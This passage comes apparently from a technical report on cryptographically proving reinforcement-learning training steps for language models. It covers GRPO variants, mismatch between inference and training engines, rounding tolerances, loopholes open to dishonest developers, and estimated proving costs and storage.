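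Updates to the BF16 weights are sparse, so the developer could update a commitment to them by changing only about 1 per cent of the entries. But nearly every master weight changes at every step, and the AdamW proof has to cover them all.

### What reinforcement learning adds

The table lists operation counts for one update to all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model with Qwen3's vocabulary. The batch has 128 prompts, each with eight 1,000-token responses.

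| Operation | Approximate number | Also in supervised fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply-adds in matrix products | 25 quadrillion | Yes |
| Exponentials in the final softmax | 156 billion | Yes |
| Square roots in AdamW | 8 billion | Yes |
| Exponentials for importance ratios | 1 million | No |
| Clipping decisions | 1 million | No |
| Divisions for advantages | 1,024 | No |
| Square roots for groups | 128 | No |

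The new operations are a tiny share of the proving work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate about 250 constraints for a floating-point exponential and 90 for a multiply-add, so calculating a ratio from two log-probabilities takes about as many constraints as three multiply-adds. This supports their view that clipping can be added to a proof of training without a new design. The only new part of the update that could add much proving work is PPO's value model, which GRPO doesn't have.

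Reinforcement learning is harder to encode accurately than supervised fine-tuning. PPO and GRPO use clipping limits that determine which tokens contribute to the gradient, and GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of a small group of rewards. Updates that round to zero can affect any proof of training, but they are a bigger problem in reinforcement learning because its learning rates are so low. The backward pass, AdamW and the gradient norm are about as hard to prove for both methods.

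### Variants that change the proof

Some alternatives to GRPO's advantages and clipping are easier to prove. For each response, RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group from its reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the advantages are 1 for the first response and about −0.33 for each of the others. The proof needs no square root, the only divisor is the constant G − 1, where G is the group size, and equal rewards give advantages of 0 without a special rule.

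CISPO caps a token's multiplier instead of setting it to 0. At a ratio of 1.3, a token in the correct response gets a multiplier of 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08. The multiplier no longer jumps when the ratio crosses the limit, so a small error in the ratio causes only a small error in the update.

GSPO uses a single ratio for each response, based on the average of its tokens' log-ratios. A 1,000-token response therefore needs one exponential and one clipping decision instead of 1,000 of each. Random rounding errors mostly cancel in the average, so fewer clipping decisions are wrong, but each wrong decision keeps or drops the gradient for the whole response.

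Other variants change how much each token counts. GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, so a token in a five-token response counts twice as much as one in a ten-token response. DAPO divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, and Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed maximum length. Division by the fixed length is the simplest to prove because the divisor is a public constant.

The proof of sampling has to determine which tokens belong to the response, whichever rule the developer declares. Lambert warns of a bug that includes prompt tokens in the loss. A dishonest developer who could choose the tokens freely might train only on sentences that praise its product.

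The developer can avoid clipping by making only one update from each fresh batch of rollouts. The policy being trained is then the same one that sampled the responses, so every ratio is 1. With RLOO, the multiplier becomes a response's reward minus the average reward of the other responses, and the proof needs no exponential, comparison or square root to calculate it. But the developer has to sample a new batch for every update, and the ratios are exactly 1 only if the inference engine and the training engine compute the same probabilities.

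## What should the proof describe when the inference and training engines disagree?

The relation so far treats the policy as one function that gives each token one probability. Real training systems usually have two such functions, because an inference engine such as vLLM generates the rollouts and a training engine such as PyTorch's FSDP computes the gradients. Both load the same weights but often give the same token slightly different probabilities. A developer who wants to prove a run has to decide which probabilities the proof should describe.

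### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Floating-point arithmetic rounds its results, so the order in which numbers are added can change the answer. BF16, the 16-bit format in which most language models train, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257, which rounds to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice, one addition at a time, therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Engines usually keep long sums in a 32-bit format, which makes the error much smaller but doesn't remove it.

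The two engines add numbers in different orders because the inference engine generates one token at a time, while the training engine processes a whole response at once. Each has its own kernels, the GPU programs that perform operations such as matrix multiplication. A kernel may also split a sum differently depending on how many requests share the batch, so even a single engine can compute different probabilities for the same prompt depending on whether it runs the prompt alone or with 63 others.

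Mixture-of-experts models amplify these errors. In each layer, a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few that score highest. If two experts score 0.501 and 0.500, a rounding error can swap them, and from that layer on the engines run different sub-networks. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the logits from the two engines. For a model without experts, the differences were about as small as expected from BF16 rounding. For a mixture-of-experts model, a few were far larger, especially when the engines had picked different experts in many layers.

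*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists several mismatches that are not caused by rounding, including wrongly reported probabilities. In the weather example, a top-p filter that drops "odd" raises the probability of "cold" from 0.30 to 0.316. An engine that samples from the filtered list but reports 0.30 gives a probability about 5 per cent too low.

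Retokenisation is another source of disagreement. A model might write "unhappy" as two tokens, "un" and "happy", although the tokeniser would encode the word as one. If the system passes text instead of token IDs to the training engine, that engine scores a token the model never sampled. A proof of sampling prevents both problems if the update uses the token IDs and probabilities from that proof. Stale weights also make the engines disagree, but the relation can account for them by specifying which version of the weights sampled each token.

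### How far apart the engines get

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two engines on text generated by Qwen3-8B, "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The engines agreed closely on most tokens, but where the inference engine produced "that", the training engine gave the highest probability, 0.56, to a colon and a line break.

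In a GRPO run with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the average difference between the engines was small in every batch, but the largest differences in log-probability came close to 1, which is a factor of about 2.7 in probability (0.30 versus 0.11, for example). *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports more extreme differences. Even early in training, the training engine gave some tokens a probability at least 0.9 lower than the inference engine did.

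Small differences matter too, because the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the probabilities of 1,000 tokens were each off by 0.1 per cent in the same direction, the response's probability would be off by a factor of 2.7.

To find out how the mismatch affects training, the zero-mismatch study built VeXact, an inference engine that uses the training engine's model code and kernels and fixes the order of every sum. Its probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. The study then ran the same training with VeXact and with vLLM. One test used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch and has no clipping.

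| Run and measure | With vLLM | With VeXact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, REINFORCE, training reward | Fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280 | Reached 0.753 |
| Same run, reward on AIME 2024 problems | Fell from 0.293 to 0.067 | Reached 0.534 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO, training reward | Fell to about 0.4 or to nearly 0, depending on the setup | Stayed around 0.93 |

Only the inference engine changed, so the mismatch is very likely the cause. VeXact also stayed stable with other random seeds, a Llama model and a second dataset. But all the training data were mathematics problems, and the main GRPO runs trained repeatedly on one small set of them. The results show that mismatch can make a long run fail, but a shorter run or one with more varied data might still succeed.

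It is less clear whether the mismatch grows during training. Qi and colleagues saw it grow before every collapse. Li and colleagues found that the part caused by the engines' arithmetic stayed roughly constant, but they trained for only 40 steps and chose runs that had not collapsed.

### Two candidates for the old probability

PPO and GRPO divide a token's current probability by its old one, but two engines can give two different old probabilities. Suppose the inference engine drew a token with probability 0.30, while the training engine gives it 0.31 with the same weights. After a few updates, the training engine gives it 0.365. Dividing by 0.30 gives a ratio of 1.22, and dividing by 0.31 gives 1.18. If the token has a positive advantage and the clipping limit is 1.2, the update excludes the token only when the ratio uses the inference engine's probability.

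Recomputation means using the training engine's old probability, and bypass means using the inference engine's. Neither prevented the damage in the VeXact comparison. With recomputation, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, then collapsed to nearly zero after step 1,665. With bypass, it fell to about 0.4.

Recomputation doesn't use the probabilities that produced the rollouts. Bypass does, but the optimiser still improves the policy as the training engine computes it, and some of those improvements don't carry over to the inference engine. In a test of the first 10 steps on school mathematics problems, 17.3 per cent of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction for their advantage, compared with none with VeXact.

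Li and colleagues separate the two effects by using all three probabilities. In the example,

log(0.365 / 0.30) = log(0.365 / 0.31) + log(0.31 / 0.30)

or 0.196 = 0.163 + 0.033. The first term on the right, the policy lag, measures how far training has moved the policy since it sampled the token. The second, the numerical discrepancy, measures how far the engines disagree about the same weights. This split suits a proof because the developer can compute the policy lag entirely in the training engine's arithmetic. The two engines meet only in the numerical discrepancy.

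### Corrections and what they add to the relation

Truncated importance sampling multiplies each token's gradient by the mismatch ratio, up to a cap. The ratio is the token's probability in the training engine divided by its probability in the inference engine, both computed with the weights that sampled the token. In the example, the ratio is 0.31 / 0.30, or about 1.03. If the probabilities were 0.90 and 0.05, the ratio would be 18, and a cap of 2 would reduce it to 2.

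Without a cap, a few tokens can dominate the update. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues divided each token's odds in the training engine by its odds in the inference engine. This ratio averaged about 7, but its square averaged 9.2 million. They propose a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the training engine's probability and λ is a constant. With λ = 1, the cap is 1.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 1.8 for one with probability 0.2.

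For very confident tokens, this cap becomes narrower than the precision of the stored log-probabilities, so the method sets a minimum width. Removing this minimum lowered average accuracy from 34.78 to 29.02 per cent. A training specification would therefore need to state the storage format of the log-probabilities as well as the formula.

The developer must also prove the inference engine's probabilities. If they came from an unproved log, a dishonest developer could report a third of the true probability for every token in text praising its product. With a cap of 3, that could triple those tokens' weight in the update. Some developers also reject whole responses when the two engines' probabilities differ too much, so false probabilities would let a dishonest developer reject any response it disliked.

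| Correction | What the developer does | What the relation has to include |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated importance sampling | Multiplies each gradient by the capped mismatch ratio | Both engines' probabilities, an exponential and a comparison for each token |
| Rejection of responses | Drops a response if its total mismatch exceeds a limit | Both engines' probabilities, a sum and a comparison |
| Score centring | Subtracts the average gradient under the inference engine's probabilities | The inference engine's probabilities for many candidate tokens at each position |
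| Batch-invariant kernels | Fixes the order of each sum, whatever the batch size | The declared order |
| FP16 | Uses a more precise 16-bit format | A scaling factor and a rule for skipped steps |
| Router replay | Makes the training engine use the inference engine's experts | A committed list of experts for each token and layer |

Truncated importance sampling combined with rejection came close to VeXact's results. Li and colleagues tested a larger mismatch by storing the inference engine's weights in an 8-bit format while training Qwen3-0.6B on a number puzzle. Without a correction, the model solved 26.4 per cent of the test problems, compared with 46.5 per cent for a run with a 16-bit inference engine. The model solved 43.2 per cent with importance sampling and 46.5 per cent with score centring, but the test set had only 64 problems, so the gap between the two corrections may be noise.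 For score centring, the inference engine reported the probabilities of its 128 most likely tokens at each position, or 128,000 probabilities for a 1,000-token response.

Batch-invariant kernels remove the mismatch only if both engines use the same kernels or exactly equivalent ones. VeXact meets this condition, so its runs need no mismatch ratio. This simplifies the relation to be proved, but the fixed order of operations makes the runs somewhat slower.

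FP16 reduces the mismatch without any of these changes to the algorithm. It has 10 fraction bits and BF16 has 7, so the next number it can represent above 1 is about 1.001, compared with 1.008 in BF16. Qi and colleagues found that switching from BF16 to FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time. GRPO in BF16 peaked at 73 per cent accuracy with one training library and 84 per cent with another before training collapsed. In FP16, accuracy reached about 99 per cent.

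FP16 has a narrower range than BF16, so very small gradients can round to zero. To prevent this, the software multiplies the loss by a large factor and divides the gradients by it afterwards. If a gradient overflows, the software skips the update and lowers the factor. In a proof, the factor has to be part of the training state, and the developer has to prove that an overflow caused each skipped update. Otherwise the developer could skip batches at will. FP16 also leaves small differences between the engines, so the relation still has to account for them.

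Router replay removes only the disagreement about which experts to use. In a model with 48 layers that each use eight experts per token, the developer has to commit to 384 choices per token. The proof of sampling must show that the inference engine's router made those choices, but the training engine can then reuse them, so the developer doesn't have to prove a second selection.

### Proving a fixed-point surrogate

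Existing proof systems mostly avoid order-dependent rounding by proving an integer version of the model. Integer sums don't depend on order, so 256 + 1 + 1 is 258 whichever order a kernel adds the terms in. If both engines used the same integer arithmetic and rounded at the same declared points, their probabilities would be identical for any batch size.

Proving an integer model works only if the developer also trains with it. If the developer trains in BF16 and proves the integer model afterwards, many honest rollouts will fail the proof of sampling. The developer could generate new rollouts with the integer model and prove a run based on those, but that run would end with different weights from the model it wants to release. Song rejects surrogates because the proof describes a computation that the GPUs didn't perform, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reject them for the same reason.

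Training in integers may be possible. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that recent Nvidia GPUs can multiply 8-bit integers and add the results in 32 bits, which would allow the usual shortcuts for proving matrix products, but they say no frontier model does all its pre-training this way. Eight bits is also much coarser than the 16 fractional bits common in fine-tuning proofs. A developer could split each 16-bit number into two 8-bit halves, but each multiplication would then require up to four 8-bit multiplications.

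An integer-trained model might also behave differently after release if customers run its weights in BF16, because the mismatch would return. Qi and colleagues observed a similar gap between the engine used to optimise the model and the engine used to deploy it. Even their most stable BF16 method scored 34 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 39 per cent for FP16.

### Proving the exact bits

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would instead prove the exact floating-point operations that the GPU performed, down to the last bit. The developer reruns a step to produce its proof, so the GPU must give the same result every time. They measured the overhead this adds on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, using eight H100 GPUs.

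| Sequence length | Ordinary training step | Deterministic training step | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 tokens | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the overhead comes from the backward pass through attention, and it grows as responses get longer. Reinforcement learning for reasoning often uses longer responses than those measured. The larger VeXact run allowed 20,480 tokens, so its overhead could well exceed 8.2 per cent. The measurements also leave out tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across GPUs. In the researchers' tests, the better of two deterministic ways to combine the GPUs' results lost 64 per cent of the communication bandwidth, though they expect a custom kernel to avoid most of this.

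Proving the arithmetic takes more work. When two BF16 numbers are multiplied and the product is added to a 32-bit total, the proof has to cover multiplying the digits, adding the exponents, lining up the product with the total and rounding the result. This takes an estimated 90 constraints, with a range of 50 to 150, but the number has not yet been measured.

Rounding rules out both sumcheck and another shortcut, Freivalds' algorithm. Freivalds' algorithm checks a claimed matrix product C = AB by picking a random vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr. The two sides add numbers in different orders, so they can round differently, and the check can reject an honestly computed product. Checking every entry directly instead would take about 50 trillion constraints for a matrix product in one layer of a 405-billion-parameter model.

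They therefore check 4,605 random entries of each product. If at least 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is 10⁻²⁰. That is enough for verifying pre-training, which is their aim, but too weak for rollouts. A 1,000-token response with Qwen3's vocabulary has about 152 million logits, and a developer who wants to plant five tokens may need to falsify only five logits. The random checks would catch any of these about 0.015 per cent of the time.

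Checking every logit would close this gap but would require a lot of computation. For a model with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the logits for a single token take about 622 million multiply-adds, or 56 billion constraints. At the speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, that would take one GPU more than 15 hours.

A bit-exact proof also ties the relation to specific hardware. GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel add and round in different ways, and each type currently needs its own hand-built constraints. In an ordinary inference engine, the order of additions may also depend on which other requests were in the batch. The witness would have to record that order for every token, unless the developer used batch-invariant kernels.

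Hardware faults can also make a step impossible to prove, even if the developer ran it honestly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A single flipped bit is enough, and later steps may already depend on the faulty one by the time anyone notices. The training specification would need a rule for handling these faults, such as returning to the last correct step, and the rule would have to prevent a dishonest developer from using it to discard results.

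### Proving that the errors stayed small

A third option is to accept any result close enough to the exact one. FlashProve-Next does this for inference, so providers can keep their ordinary floating-point engines. For each kind of operation, Song defines a rounding contract that limits how far the engine's result may be from the exact one. For example, storing a number in BF16 may change it by at most about 0.4 per cent, and storing it in FP16 by at most about 0.05 per cent.

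The error that the contract allows must depend on the size of the numbers that go into a sum, because a fixed percentage of the final answer can be too small. Suppose an engine stores 100 and −99 with errors of up to 0.4 per cent each and then adds them. The exact answer is 1, but an honestly run engine could get anything from about 0.2 to 1.8. FlashProve-Next computes the allowed error inside the proof for each operation.

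Each check starts from the inputs the engine actually used, which the provider has committed to, so that errors don't build up. The provider has to commit to the inputs of every matrix product, because checking only at the end of each layer would allow errors tens of times larger than the real ones.

This created a loophole in an earlier version. A provider could skip half the layers and claim that the inputs to those layers' matrix products were zero. Any matrix times zero is zero, so almost every check passed. In Song's test, this saved 38 per cent of the computation, but the checks counted only about 0.01 per cent as wrong. FlashProve-Next now also checks the operations that produced the inputs, up to three levels back, and counts the full 38 per cent as wrong. Song leaves a more elaborate trick of this kind out of scope.

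FlashProve-Next makes 105 random checks each of the token draws, the computation for the input, and the computation for the generated tokens. Operations that take more computation are more likely to be checked. If at least half of any of these three groups is bad, its 105 checks miss the problem with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider who tried 2⁶⁴ times would have less than a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of passing.

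But the default threshold of one half lets a provider replace just under half of the generated tokens, and it applies to the computation too. A provider could get just under half of the computation wrong for the input, and just under half wrong for the generated tokens.

That threshold would be far too loose for a training run. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, the reference policy's forward pass accounts for about a quarter of the computation in a GRPO update with a KL penalty. A developer could falsify that entire pass and stay below the threshold. Advantages and clipping take so little computation that random checks weighted by computation would almost never reach them. A training version would have to prove these small steps in full, as FlashProve-Next already does for some of its own rules, such as limits on which tokens a response may contain.

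Even small tolerances give a dishonest developer some freedom. When the engine computes its logits in 32-bit precision, a provider sampling at temperature 1 can pass off a particular unlikely token as honestly sampled in at most about 0.25 per cent of draws. With BF16 logits, the limit is roughly 8 to 24 per cent, so Song requires 32-bit logits.

With AdamW, even a tiny error tolerance could let a developer choose the direction of a full-sized update. Suppose a weight's true gradient is 0.0000002 and the contract allows an error of 0.000001. The developer can then claim a gradient of either sign. At the first step, AdamW divides the gradient by its own size, so the weight moves by about the learning rate in the direction the developer chose. Later steps average over past gradients, but a developer who claimed the same sign each time could still steer any weight whose gradient was small enough.

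An honest run can be falsely rejected if the contract fails at any point. Song reports no false rejections in 1.85 million blocks of matrix and expert computations and 1.96 million rows of other operations, from five models. In another configuration, however, some kernels broke the assumed contract. These tests cover only inference, so a proof of training would also need contracts for the backward pass and the optimiser.

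### Putting both engines in the relation

Mismatch rules out a relation with a single, unspecified policy function, but the developer can still write one that defines each engine separately:

rollout, q = Sample(inference engine, weights, prompt, seed)

p = Score(training engine, weights, rollout)

next state = Update(state, reference policy, prompts, rollouts, rewards, p, q)

Here q and p are the two engines' probabilities for the sampled tokens. The update uses their ratio as in truncated importance sampling, so the disagreement becomes part of the declared algorithm. If the inference engine stores its weights in 8 bits, the relation must also specify how those weights are derived from the training engine's.

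This relation describes what many developers already do, and the experiments with corrections suggest that such runs can train well. However, the developer has to prove two numerical systems. With one shared arithmetic and one update per batch, the forward pass proved for sampling can also serve as the forward pass of the update. If the backward pass counts as two forward passes, the proof then covers the equivalent of three. Two engines need separate forward passes, which raises the total to four, a third more, even if both engines are equally easy to prove.

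The developer could prove the training engine exactly but allow small errors in the inference engine, which is harder to make deterministic. The tolerance would then affect the mismatch ratio as well as the choice of tokens. If q could be off by 1 per cent, so could the weight of each token below the cap, which seems acceptable compared with the risk of planted tokens. A rule that drops whole responses would be more sensitive to such errors, because a small one could decide whether a borderline response is dropped.

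For a first proof, using the same arithmetic in both engines looks like the better choice. It removes the mismatch ratio and the second forward pass, and the VeXact runs suggest that it also makes training more stable. Integer arithmetic would be the easiest to prove, but it would work only if a model can learn well enough with it. A developer who can't change its inference engine would need the two-engine proof.

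## What would proving one reinforcement learning step cost?

Nobody appears to have proved a full GRPO step, so the work required must be estimated by adding up measurements of its parts. Judging by the faster published systems, proving a step on a batch of about a million tokens would take one GPU between a day and a week. A GRPO step takes more work to prove than a supervised fine-tuning step mostly because it involves more tokens, since the work per token is at most a third greater.

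### Counting passes through the model

Proving time grows roughly with the amount of arithmetic. If a forward pass over one token takes 1 unit of arithmetic, a backward pass takes about 2, since it has twice as many matrix products.

Supervised fine-tuning therefore takes 3 units per token. DPO takes 4 because it adds a forward pass through the reference policy, but the developer can prove that pass once and reuse the scores if training goes through the data again. GRPO with a rule-based reward and no KL penalty also takes 4, 1 for sampling and 3 for the update. It takes only 3 if the sampling and training engines use the same arithmetic and one forward pass can serve for both.

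PPO takes about 9 units if its four models are the same size. Sampling, the reference policy and the reward model take 1 unit each, and the policy and the value model take 3 each to train.

Each batch in the table has 128 prompts and 512 tokens per response. Supervised fine-tuning uses one response per prompt, DPO uses two, and the reinforcement learning methods use 16.

| Method | Units per token | Tokens | Cost relative to supervised fine-tuning |
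|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3 | 65,536 | 1 |
| DPO | 4 | 131,072 | 2.7 |
| GRPO, shared forward pass | 3 | 1,048,576 | 16 |
| GRPO, separate passes | 4 | 1,048,576 | 21 |
| PPO | 9 | 1,048,576 | 48 |

PPO doesn't need groups of responses, though. With seven rollouts per prompt, it would cost slightly less to prove than GRPO with 16.

These counts ignore the prompt tokens and assume that the developer trains every weight and makes one update per batch. A second update on the same rollouts would add 3 units per token to GRPO and 6 to PPO. In the earlier example of dynamic sampling, discarded rollouts meant that the developer had to prove 76 per cent more rollouts than it trained on, which would raise GRPO's 4 units to 4.76. LoRA reduces a backward pass from 2 units to about 1, because the frozen matrices need no weight gradients.

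### Where the count goes wrong

Some of the proving work doesn't depend on the number of tokens. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, which shares an author with *VeriLoRA*, reports further tests of that system on a 7-billion-parameter model. Proving a fine-tuning step took 38 seconds with 64 tokens and 76 seconds with 512. Eight times as many tokens took only twice as long, partly because opening the commitments to the frozen weights took about 11.5 seconds at every length.

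Long responses take longer to prove per token, because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves integer versions of Qwen models on a single GPU. For Qwen2.5-32B, four sequences of 4,096 tokens took 253 seconds, while one sequence of 16,384 tokens, the same total, took 398 seconds, or 57 per cent longer.

The count also predicts proving time poorly for mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token, yet Solberg took 84.7 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens, compared with 121.8 seconds for Qwen3-32B, which uses all of its parameters.

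### Proving a million sampled tokens

The rollouts in the GRPO batch would take about 8.5 days to prove at the 86 tokens a minute that Gailly and colleagues report for DeepProve, or about 9.4 hours at their distributed speed of 1,855 tokens a minute.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that the slower figure is for a very small model, the 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3, on a CPU server. The same paper repeated one of DeepProve's tests and got 57 tokens a minute, close to the 64 that DeepProve's developers reported for a similar setup. But DeepProve's timer starts only after the software has run the model and recorded its intermediate values. With that stage included, 512 tokens took 1,615 seconds, or 19 tokens a minute. At that speed the batch would take 38 days.

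Solberg's system is much faster, even though its model is more than 100 times larger. It takes 253 seconds for 16,384 tokens, so the batch would take 4.5 hours on one GPU, assuming that 512-token rollouts take no longer per token than the 4,096-token sequences in the test. Solberg prices a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so the batch would cost about $16.

Sable is also the closest published match to the sampling condition. Its proof covers every generated token, the random draw that produced it, and the stopping rule. DeepProve proves only greedy token choices, and FlashProve-Next checks only a sample of the draws.

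A developer would still have to solve several problems before using Sable for training:

- The rollouts have to come from the integer model, whose perplexity is 8.3 per cent higher than that of the BF16 original.
- The proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. A frozen model that appeared in 64 proofs per training step would reach that number after about 310 steps.
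- The proofs are large. If each one covered 4,096 tokens, a single training step would produce about 36 GB of proofs, and checking them would take one CPU core about 81 minutes. Solberg plans to compress them with recursion but has built only part of that system.

### Adding the rewards and the update

Exact-answer rewards add almost nothing to these times, but a reward model would add more. Liao and colleagues report 206.1 seconds for their largest model. At that rate, proving 2,048 scores would take about 117 hours on one GPU, or about 29 hours if the developer could bind the weights once for the whole batch. Newer software might reduce this much further, because a score takes one forward pass and Sable could prove a pass through a larger model over the same tokens in 4.5 hours.

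The best available guide to proving the update is the VeriLoRA test in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, which took 76.1 seconds for a 512-token example. At that rate, 2,048 rollouts would take about 43 hours. Opening the frozen weights once for the whole batch would save 6.5 of those hours. The 43-hour estimate is probably too low for most GRPO runs, because VeriLoRA trains only small adapters and doesn't prove AdamW.

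| Part of the batch | Source | Model and hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Gailly and colleagues | Gemma 3 270M, one CPU server | 8.5 days |
| Rollouts | Gailly and colleagues | Distributed over several machines | 9.4 hours |
| Rollouts | Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B, one GPU | 4.5 hours |
| Scores from a reward model | Liao and colleagues | 8B reward model, one GPU | 117 hours |
| Update | *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* | 7B model with adapters, one GPU | 43 hours |

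These times are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. They come from different models, machines and kinds of proof, so their sum isn't the proving time of any real system.

At the same VeriLoRA rate, proving the supervised batch of 128 examples would take 2.7 hours. Proving the DPO batch of 128 pairs would take 5.4 hours, plus the time for the reference scores, which Sable could prove in about 34 minutes for its larger model. If the times that Akgül and colleagues report are right, the supervised batch would take under 10 seconds. With estimates this far apart, even the proving time for supervised fine-tuning is very uncertain.

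Applying the same proving rate to every method gives a fairer comparison. If a developer could prove backward passes as efficiently as Sable proves forward passes, one GPU could prove the supervised batch for a 32-billion-parameter model in about 51 minutes and the DPO batch in 2.2 hours. GRPO would take 18 hours, or 13.5 with a shared forward pass, and PPO would take about 40 hours.

Proving time would grow faster than response length. If each of the 2,048 rollouts had 16,384 tokens, as in many reasoning runs, Sable would need about 226 hours to prove the sampling alone. That is 50 times as long as it would need for 512-token rollouts, though there are only 32 times as many tokens.

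A developer who trains every weight must also commit to new weights after each step. Song's software took 655 seconds to commit to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B. Those 11 minutes would add about 1% to the 18 hours for a GRPO batch and about a fifth to the 51 minutes for a supervised batch.

### Using more GPUs

More GPUs shorten the wait for a proof but don't reduce the total work. With 64 GPUs, the developer could prove the batch's rollouts with Sable in about 4 minutes instead of 4.5 hours on one GPU, but would still use 4.5 GPU-hours. Similarly, DeepProve's distributed mode is about 22 times as fast as the single server because it uses more machines, though each machine needs less memory.

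The developer can also prove different training steps at the same time. Training has to run in order because each step starts from the weights the previous one produced. But once the run is over, the developer knows the state before and after every step, so it can prove the steps in any order and then combine the proofs with recursion.

At 18 GPU-hours per step, a run of 1,000 steps would need 18,000 GPU-hours of proving. That would take 18 hours on 1,000 GPUs or 7.5 days on 100, plus the time to combine the proofs. A developer might accept either delay if the auditor only needs the result before the model's release.

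The commitments can't wait, however, because the developer has to publish them before it learns the random numbers for the next rollouts.

### Storing the run

To prove a step later, the developer has to recover the exact state it started from. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the master weights and AdamW's two averages, stored in 32-bit format, take 12 bytes per parameter, or 96 GB. Saving them after each of 1,000 steps would take 96 TB.

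Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that saving the last 100 versions of a 405-billion-parameter model would take 81 TB, which they consider modest for a company that trains at that scale. But their estimate counts only the BF16 weights, at 2 bytes each. Saving the master weights and AdamW's averages for the same 100 versions would take about 486 TB.

Replaying part of the run takes much less storage. If the developer saves the 8-billion-parameter model's state every 50 steps, 1,000 steps take about 1.9 TB. The developer can then recover any step in between by rerunning at most 49 updates. This works only if training is deterministic and the developer also saves details such as the random seeds and the choice of kernels.

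In reinforcement learning, the developer should also save the rollouts so that a replay can skip text generation, which takes most of the time in ordinary training. At 4 bytes per token, the million tokens in the batch take up only about 4 MB.

The intermediate values are far too large to keep in GPU memory at once. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving one LoRA step of a 7-billion-parameter model with VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total. VeriLoRA fits on an 80 GB GPU because it handles one layer at a time and reuses the memory. Solberg's system also works layer by layer, and recomputes some values instead of storing them.

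A proof can still be impossible for lack of memory. A step with a 13-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens was too large for a 40 GB GPU but finished on an 80 GB one. DeepProve needed 260 GB of ordinary memory for 1,024 tokens with its 270-million-parameter model.

### Why the published overheads differ so much

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite Baker et al. for the highest estimate, which puts the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times. At that rate, a training step that takes one second would take almost six days to prove. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this figure for existing methods, but estimate that their own design would add only 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of pre-training.

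The two figures measure different things. The 2 to 10 per cent covers deterministic kernels, hashing and storage during training. It excludes the proofs, which the developer would generate only for the steps the auditor picks.

Only part of this saving carries over to reinforcement learning. The developer could hash and store its updates in much the same way, but the estimate doesn't include deterministic text generation. Spot checks are also less likely to catch cheating that affects only a few steps. If a dishonest developer planted false rollouts in 5 of 1,000 steps, checking 20 random steps would cut the proving work by a factor of 50, but would catch at least one of the five only about 10 per cent of the time.

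Estimates for inference carry over better, because proving a finished rollout takes one forward pass over the text. The closest comparison is prefill, the pass in which an inference engine reads a whole prompt at once. Song cites a proving time of 71 to 93 times prefill for FlashProve, and about 72 times elsewhere in the same paper. FlashProve is Anthropic's system and is separate from Song's FlashProve-Next. Solberg reports a similar ratio for Sable, whose proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with its integer model.

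According to Solberg, FlashProve proves about 111 tokens a second on one H100 GPU with Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. At that rate, the million-token batch would take about 2.6 hours. But FlashProve's default proof checks only one greedy token for each stretch of 1,024 tokens, and it can't prove random sampling. Its speed is therefore a guide to how long proving the forward pass would take, without the added time for proving random sampling.

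Song's overhead figure of about 103 times understates the overhead for a training run, because it compares the proof with generating one response at a time, whereas reinforcement learning generates many at once. In Song's tests of the inference engine, a batch of 32 produced about 24 times as many tokens a second as a single response. Compared with generation in batches of that size, the overhead would be closer to 2,500 times, and the proof would still check only a sample of the tokens.

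Reinforcement learning could have a lower relative overhead than supervised fine-tuning, even though its proofs take longer. Generating a response token by token is slow, but the developer can prove the finished response in one pass. Suppose generation takes 70 per cent of a GRPO step and the update's 3 units take 10 per cent each. If proving a unit takes 80 times as long as running it, proving all 4 units, including one for the pass over the response, takes 32 times as long as running the step. A supervised step has no slow generation, so proving it would take 80 times as long as running it.

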